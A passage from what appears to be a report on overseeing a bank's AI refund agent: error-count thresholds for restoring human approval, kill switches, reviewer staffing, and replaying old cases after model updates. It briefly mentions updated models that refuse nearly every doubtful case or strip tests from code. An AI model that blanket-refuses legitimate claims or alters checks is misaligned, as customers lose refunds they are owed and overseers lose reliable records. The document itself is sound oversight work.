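The bank can apply the Basel scheme's statistical boundaries to its refund sample. Amber starts at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model would stay at or below at least 95% of the time. Red uses the same rule with 99.99%. If the bank checks 1,000 refunds and sets an error limit of 0.1%, amber starts at three errors and red at six.

| Errors in the sample | Chance at 0.1% | Chance at 0.5% | Response |
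|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 92% | 12% | None |
| 3–5 | 8% | 49% | Check another 3,000 refunds from the same month |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 38% | Go back one step |

The amber response costs $12,000 and takes only as long as the checking, because the refunds are already in the log. In the new sample, an agent with a 0.1% error rate would average three errors, and one with a 0.5% rate would average 15. If the bank goes back a step at eight or more errors, it will do so wrongly for the better agent about 1% of the time and fail to do so for the worse agent about 2% of the time. This is far more reliable than guessing from three errors, though the bank has to allow for errors its reviewers miss.

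Going back one step means people approve the hard refunds and check 20% of the rest. Restoring approval for every refund would cost $76,000 a month more than the 5% sample. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers who catch 70% of errors would prevent only $17,500 of losses. Full approval pays for itself only when the error rate is above 2.3%, or about 23 errors in the sample. It still makes sense below that level if the bank can't find the cause and the errors might get worse, or if the errors are harming customers in ways the loss figures don't include.

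Two smaller Basel rules are worth copying. Under the first, if a bank can't calculate a day's result, that day counts as an exception. A sampled refund with missing documents should likewise count as an error, because otherwise gaps in the log would improve the agent's record. Under the second, the bank must document and explain every exception, even while its model is in the green zone.

The comparison with the Basel count has limits. A trading desk's result is clear from market prices every day, whereas a person has to judge whether a refund was handled correctly and may miss the error. An exception, meaning a day when the loss exceeds the model's estimate, isn't necessarily a mistake either, since even a perfect model should have a few each year. The Basel count also gives the same weight to a loss just above the estimate and one ten times as large. This is tolerable for refunds, which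 have a cap, but not for payment repairs, where a single disastrous payment should be enough to bring back human approval. Finally, extra capital helps the bank survive a loss, but it doesn't repay a customer who was wrongly refused a refund.

A year of data would also be too slow for refunds. The agent handles 240,000 of them in that time.

### Earning looser control again

After too many small errors, the agent has to pass the promotion test again. The test requires 16,960 reviews, which cost about $68,000 whether they take 25 days under full approval or four months if reviewers check 20% of the agent's work. If a bank has enough reviewers, restoring full approval therefore protects customers better during the test and completes it sooner for the same money.

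If the bank finds no cause, it should be wary of just testing the agent again, because a bad agent will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. The Basel scheme prevents an easy restart by keeping each exception in the count for 12 months. The invented bank could allow one new attempt every six months, when the agent's permission comes up for renewal anyway.

Statistics matter less after a severe event, because even a long clean run reveals little about rare faults. The bank needs to understand the cause and block it. If the bank brought approval back because of a failure at another firm, it can lift it sooner. An agent's good record in its own action class is still good evidence if the agent resists several versions of the attack that succeeded elsewhere and the hard limits work.

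### Does DBS withdraw models automatically?

Singh, who runs an AI advisory firm, writes in *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (2026) that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, automatically pulls a model from production if any live metric breaches a preset threshold, then runs it again in a shadow environment. This would be a useful precedent.

DBS's own accounts of its AI governance don't confirm this. The relevant pages of its *Sustainability Report 2025* describe a register of models, approval workflows and monitoring after deployment. Its *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* (2025) adds a risk-based approach and senior managers accountable for it. Neither account mentions automatic withdrawal, nor does the *CIO statement*, the technology chapter of DBS's 2025 annual report.

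FutureCIO's *Take small steps and have kill switch in AI journey* reports that Nimish Panchmatia, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, said there should be a kill switch for everything. This is the closest support for the claim that DBS automatically restores human approval after errors, but a kill switch may need a person to press it. DBS may well have an automatic rule that it hasn't published. Until it publishes one, another bank can copy the idea but shouldn't cite DBS as proof that it works.

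### Untested shutdown procedures

A bank needs a working way to stop an agent even if it normally plans to tighten approval by only one step. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals picked the one area of incident response, out of four, where their institution was least prepared. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline combined these into 72%, which makes banks look worse prepared than the evidence shows. Someone whose bank has a decent kill switch could still pick it as the weakest area, so the survey doesn't show how many banks lack one.

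Surveys that covered testing are more informative, though they include all industries. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA reports elsewhere that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly.

In a survey of 950 US business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, one in five organisations had tested their plan for responding to AI failures. Another 48% had an untested plan, according to The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*. Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) reports that banks were more likely than any other industry to describe their AI controls as untested, but only 50 of the respondents were from banks. ISACA serves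 the people who do such testing and Grant Thornton sells advice on it, so both have some interest in reporting a gap, but the true figures for testing are probably still well below 100%.

Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that banks need a rehearsed plan covering who has authority, what the trigger and fallback are, and who notifies the regulator and the customer. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, accountability spread across a committee tends to stall when speed matters most. For refunds, the bank could let the manager on duty tighten control on their own but require the risk manager's agreement to loosen it again.

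Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, warned in the same article that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. He recommends slowing the agent first, then limiting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it. That order suits a gradual rise in errors, but after a break-in or a severe event, the bank should stop the agent first.

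### Finding enough reviewers

If the bank restores approval for all 20,000 refunds a month, it needs enough staff to review them. Suppose each review takes five minutes, which costs the $4 in the example if staff are paid $48 an hour. The reviews then take 1,667 hours a month. A full-time employee might have 120 hours a month for reviews after holidays, training, meetings and breaks, so the bank needs about 14 people. It would need eight or nine if each review took three minutes, and 28 if each took ten.

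Checking 1,000 refunds a month takes 83 hours, less than one full-time job. After a year, the other 13 reviewers will have moved to other jobs. DBS, for example, has moved customer service staff into relationship and wealth planning roles as AI changed their work. This is good for the staff, but a bank that reassigns its refund reviewers may have trouble getting them back at a day's notice.

If the bank returned to per-action approval with only four trained reviewers, they could review 5,760 refunds a month. The queue would grow by about 475 a day, and within a few weeks managers would be under pressure to approve refunds in bulk without checking each one. Going back only one step would require about 4,500 reviews a month, which four people can handle, so the number of reviewers in reserve also limits which kinds of reversion are realistic.

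The bank can remedy this by spreading the sampled reviews over more people. If 14 employees with other jobs share the 1,000 monthly checks, each does about 71 a month, which takes about six hours. Apart from some extra training, this costs no more than having one specialist do them all, and the bank keeps 14 people who know the refund rules. It also has to arrange in advance for their managers to release them during an incident.

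Returning reviewers may not be good at the job straight away. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff overlooking the mistakes of a system that is usually right. An incident will make reviewers more careful, but perhaps not for long, judging by the coders Dissanayake and colleagues studied. The bank should therefore add seeded errors to the queue from the first day and measure the catch rate again.

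The bank can test its staff and software together by restoring full human approval for one ordinary day each quarter. Reviewing that day's roughly 670 refunds costs about $2,700. If the queue is still growing at five o'clock, the bank learns before an incident that it has too few reviewers.

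## Deciding how much of the record survives a model update

After a bank relaxes approval for an agent, that agent will eventually change. The supplier releases a new model, someone rewrites the instructions, or the agent gets access to another database. The bank then has to decide whether the old version's thousands of error-free refunds still count for the new one.

### What the record describes

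IMDA lists an agent's parts as a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols for reaching those tools, with controls and logging around the whole. A track record belongs to one configuration, meaning one combination of these parts. Suppose the refund agent gains access to customers' earlier claims. Its model and instructions are the same, but it may now refuse refunds it used to pay, and its old error rate was measured when it lacked this information.

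An agent's memory is hard to account for because it changes without anyone releasing an update. If the agent keeps notes on past disputes, it works with different information in June than in January. The bank can clear the memory after each case, or save a copy every month and treat each copy as part of the version. For refunds, clearing the memory loses little information because the customer's file already holds the history.

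The configuration also includes the harness (the software that selects the model's input and carries out its commands) and the effort setting (which controls how long the model reasons before it answers).

### Model updates that changed behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of how updates change a model's behavior, is now old. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite without working through the steps, so it hadn't necessarily got worse at arithmetic. A refund agent could fail in a similar way if an update made it refuse almost every doubtful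 claim.

Models have improved a lot since then, but updates still change what they do on unchanged tasks. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, a 2026 study of coding models, found that Claude Haiku 3 always preserved small tests embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 always removed them, and Haiku 4.5 always preserved them again. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), one coding agent's score fell from 76.8% to 75.6% when it moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, which could be chance, but another's fell from 78.0% to 71.2% after the same move. How well a new model works therefore seems to depend partly on the software around it, so a bank can't know from a supplier's test results how its own agent will do.

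A model update can introduce errors that average scores hide. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one coding test, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, depending on the pair of models, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those, or at least 6%. The study used small open models, which a bank probably wouldn't use for refunds.

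The rate can be much lower. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often newer models lost an ability their predecessors had for judging search results. The rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but a different prompt for the same job gave much higher rates in nearly all model families. Even 2.3% would be 23 times the invented bank's limit if every such loss produced a wrong refund.

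A model's answers can also change while its name stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. In the paper's own trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The trial used only 25 prompts, run a few times each, so this could be ordinary variation. Still, a bank that reruns the same few hundred cases every week might notice an unannounced fault.

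### Changes outside the model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of a coding agent's harness on 50 programming tasks. The later releases used nearly twice as much computation without solving significantly more tasks. Changes to the parts that communicate with the model and choose what information it receives were most often associated with worse results, while changes to security features were mostly harmless. Whenever the researchers traced a drop in quality to a specific change, that change had passed the project's automated checks.

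Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default effort setting, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like one vague decline in quality. A bank should therefore make one change at a time where it can.

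New instructions can also improve an agent. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and revised instruction files for four coding agents. With the revised files, the agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average. The old error rate may therefore overstate the new version's error rate as easily as understate it.

### Which changes should trigger a review

IMDA suggests defining what triggers a change review, such as a new model or tool, a shift in the business, a drop in performance or a new regulation. Model updates and changes in autonomy count as material changes and may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

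Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA takes a similar view. He told Daly that a company should reassess its controls whenever it changes an agent's model, tools, prompt or mandate, but he would set "a risk-based AI-agent change trigger rather than treating every update equally". A full review of every update would be impractical for some software. The five harness projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

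IMDA counts prompt refinements as minor changes that may need only a lighter review, but the instruction that hurt Claude Code was two sentences long. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, so the table ranks changes by how much of the refund record they put in doubt. The ranking is a judgement. "Replay" means giving the new version old cases and comparing its decisions with those in the log.

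| Change | Part of the record in doubt | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another supplier or family | All of it | Approve every action, replay, and repeat the promotion test |
| New version of the same model, or a lower effort setting | All of it until the replay | Replay, then run both versions on live cases |
| Different method of selecting what the model sees | All of it until the replay | Replay |
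| New tool, data source or permission | Every case where the agent could use it | Replay and challenge cases, with any new kind of action starting under approval |
| Edited instructions | Mainly the cases the edit concerns | Replay |
| Growing memory | A little more each month | Replay a fixed set regularly |
| Tighter hard limit or extra logging | Very little | Check that the control works |

The bank can apply Dimitriadis's advice to burdensome responses, such as restoring human approval, and still run a replay after almost every change because a replay takes little effort.

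### When the old model disappears

A bank can postpone an update only while the supplier keeps the old model running. Suppliers retire models on a schedule, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice for its public ones. In 60 days the invented bank's agent handles 40,000 refunds but only 400 payment repairs. Even for refunds, complaints can take up to 90 days to arrive, so a record started at the notice will miss the later ones. The bank should start testing a successor when it comes out instead of waiting for the retirement notice.

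A model can become unavailable without notice. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

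This could happen again. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes a de facto licensing system for AI models, based on a framework the administration hasn't published. It is unclear which models the framework covers, so a bank can't tell whether its own is at risk.

In those 18 days, the invented bank would have received about 12,000 refund claims. Having people approve a substitute model's decisions on all of them would have cost $48,000, if the bank had enough reviewers and a substitute that worked. The agent tests in *AgentAssay* (2026) include swapping in another model or an older version. A bank could likewise replay old refund claims every quarter on a reserve model, preferably from a different supplier.

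The restored models weren't quite the same service either. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that a more cautious filter would flag more harmless requests and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Programming requests are more likely to trigger the filter than refunds, but if Opus 4.8 decides a refund, that refund doesn't belong in Fable 5's record. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older model. The bank's log should therefore record both the model requested and the model that answered for each request.

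### Options for the old record

The cautious choice is to restart the record from zero after each update. If the refund agent is updated every two months, repeating the $68,000 promotion test each time would cost about $407,000 a year, over 40% of the cost of never relaxing approval. For payment repairs, even the shortest test takes 15 months, so the bank might replace each version before it finished the test.

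The bank could also discount the old record by counting each old action as a fraction of a new one. If the old version has 2,000 clean repairs and the bank counts each as half, the new version starts with 1,000 and needs 1,995 more, which takes 10 months instead of 15. But nothing in the data shows that half is the right fraction. A uniform discount also suits an update that makes the agent slightly worse at everything, whereas the Haiku example suggests that an update can leave most behaviour unchanged and completely change one part.

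A better discount is based on how often updates go wrong. Suppose one in ten of the bank's past updates raised the error rate to 0.5%, and the others left it at 0.05%. After 532 clean actions by the new version, the probability that this update raised the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Completing 532 actions takes less than a day for refunds and almost three months for repairs. But a bank with only a handful of past updates doesn't know whether one in ten or one in three goes wrong.

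With replay, the bank keeps the old verdict wherever both versions make the same decision, and people judge only the decisions that differ. The old model's decisions are in the log, so the model itself doesn't have to be available, and replay would have worked even during the June suspension.

The bank can also run both versions side by side on live cases, with the new one in shadow. If they differ on 2% of refunds, people have to judge 400 differences a month, which costs $1,600. Running both versions covers current cases, including any new kinds of claim, but the old model has to stay available. For most model updates, it makes sense to use replay first and then run both versions side by side for a month.

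Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old version of the model for the cases most likely to go wrong. No single signal identified these cases reliably across tasks and updates. The signals they used also require access to a model's internal workings, which suppliers of closed models don't provide.

### Replaying 3,000 refunds

Suppose the old version has decided 3,000 refund requests without a known error. The bank runs the new version on the same cases, using each customer's file as it stood on the original date and blocking all payments. The two versions agree on 2,940 cases and differ on 60.

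*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines this share as behavioural drift:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a case and g is the outcome each version chooses for it. D is 60 ÷ 3,000, or 2%, and the 60 cases whose outcomes changed need inspection. *RADE* notes that some of the changes may be improvements, so a figure above zero doesn't mean the update has failed.

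Reviewers judge the 60 cases without knowing which version made which decision. In 56, both decisions are acceptable. For example, one version paid at once and the other asked for a receipt first. In the other four, the new version is wrong. Reviewing the 60 cases costs $240, compared with $12,000 for all 3,000.

The bank can then work out the new version's total errors:

new version's errors = old version's errors − errors it corrects + errors it introduces

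In this example the total is 0 − 0 + 4 = 4. The upper bound is the error rate at which the agent would have only a 5% chance of making four or fewer errors in 3,000 cases. That rate is about 0.31%, three times the bank's 0.1% limit, so the new version fails. It would have failed with even one new error, which gives an upper bound of 0.16%.

A new version that fails the test may still be within the limit, since an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would make four or more errors in 3,000 refunds about 35% of the time. The comparison is also unfair if the bank uses only the error-free cases that led to the old version's promotion, because the new version can only match the old one or do worse on them. The bank should add cases from after the promotion, including every error it knows about.

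A larger replay is fairer and still cheap. If it used 16,960 past refunds, as in the promotion test, and decisions again differed on 2% of them, people would judge about 340 cases for $1,360, and the new version would be allowed up to ten errors in total.

Meanwhile, the bank should keep the old version if it can. If it can't, going back one step is enough. Even at the upper bound, the new version would get 61 refunds wrong a month and cost the bank about $15,000, far less than full review would cost.

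The bank might also rewrite the instructions to correct the four errors. It should then test the result on different cases, because it has now fitted the instructions to the original 3,000. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) deals with this by hiding the old tests from the software that rewrites an agent's instructions, then measuring how many of those tests the revised agent still passes.

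Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so some differences may have nothing to do with the update. If the bank reruns the old version on the 3,000 cases and 20 answers differ from the log, perhaps a third of the 60 differences are ordinary variation. The bank can measure this variation only while the old model is still running. It should also run the new version more than once on each case. An error that occurs in one run out of five has a 49% chance of appearing at least once in three runs.

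### What replay misses

Replay can't find errors that reviewers missed and the new version repeats. If reviewers approved a wrong refund and the new version makes the same mistake, replay counts it as agreement, and the error could survive one update after another. The bank can correct old verdicts when late complaints arrive, and have someone decide a random sample of the agreed cases from scratch, though a small sample will find only the common errors.

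A crude comparison also hides differences. *RADE* states that its measure cannot detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version refunds $180 and the new one refunds $175, the measure treats them as the same because both authorised a refund. The bank should compare the amount, the account and the reason, as well as which records each version opened.

Effects that unfold over several steps are harder to test. If the new version asks the customer for a police report that the old version never requested, the log contains no reply to that request. Some honest customers would send the report, and others would give up and lose their money. Running the two versions side by side leaves the same gap, because customers respond only to the version that is acting. A simulated customer can fill in the missing replies, but they are based on guesses about how people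 behave. Dimitriadis told Daly that auditors of agents need to test the full path of actions, including unexpected paths. For the refund agent, the best test is probably to let the new version handle a small random share of live cases from start to finish, with a person approving each payment.

Old cases don't contain attacks designed for the new model either, so the bank has to repeat its challenge cases after every model update.

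Despite these gaps, replay could matter most for payment repairs. Each version may be replaced before it completes the test, but the record can keep growing across updates if the bank replays earlier versions' cases on each new one. After two years the bank would have 4,800 repairs to replay. If the new version handled 2% of them differently, people would have to judge 96 repairs, at a cost of $3,840. The longer record still couldn't rule out a rare disaster, so it wouldn't be enough to end human approval of repairs.

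### Agreeing on the tests before the update

Medical software has a similar problem, because a manufacturer that improves an authorised product may need to seek authorisation again. For AI-enabled devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

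An FDA plan has three parts, and the invented bank could write its own version of each.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | What the bank could write for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it expects to make | New versions of the same model, with the same tools and $500 cap |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests, pass marks and method of releasing the update | Replay 16,960 cases with at most ten errors, run both versions for a month, then start with 10% of routine refunds |
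| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the tests address them | A rise in the error rate to 0.5% would cost about $20,000 before the sample is likely to reveal it |

The refund team and the risk manager agree on the pass mark before either knows the result, as they do for a promotion. A change outside the plan, such as a new supplier or a higher cap, goes through the promotion process.

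The comparison is inexact because a device manufacturer usually controls its own software and can say what will change, while a bank often receives a new model with little explanation. The bank's plan therefore has to rely more on testing the updated agent. The plan also lacks the independent review that the FDA gives a manufacturer's plan.

Chishti and colleagues propose something similar for any company that depends on a supplier's model. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by risk, and blocks any update that misses a threshold in any group. They concede that they set their thresholds by intuition. The invented bank can instead calculate a pass mark from the error rate it has already defined as tolerable. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the model, the prompts or the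 main documents change. The results also document why the company accepted an update or went back to the old version.

Returning to an older model needs its own test. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that doing so after a successful upgrade can cause many more regressions than the upgrade did. The plan should cover both this and a forced switch. For a forced switch, it should name the reserve model and the level of approval that model starts under, because a bank with 90 minutes' notice won't have time to work these out.
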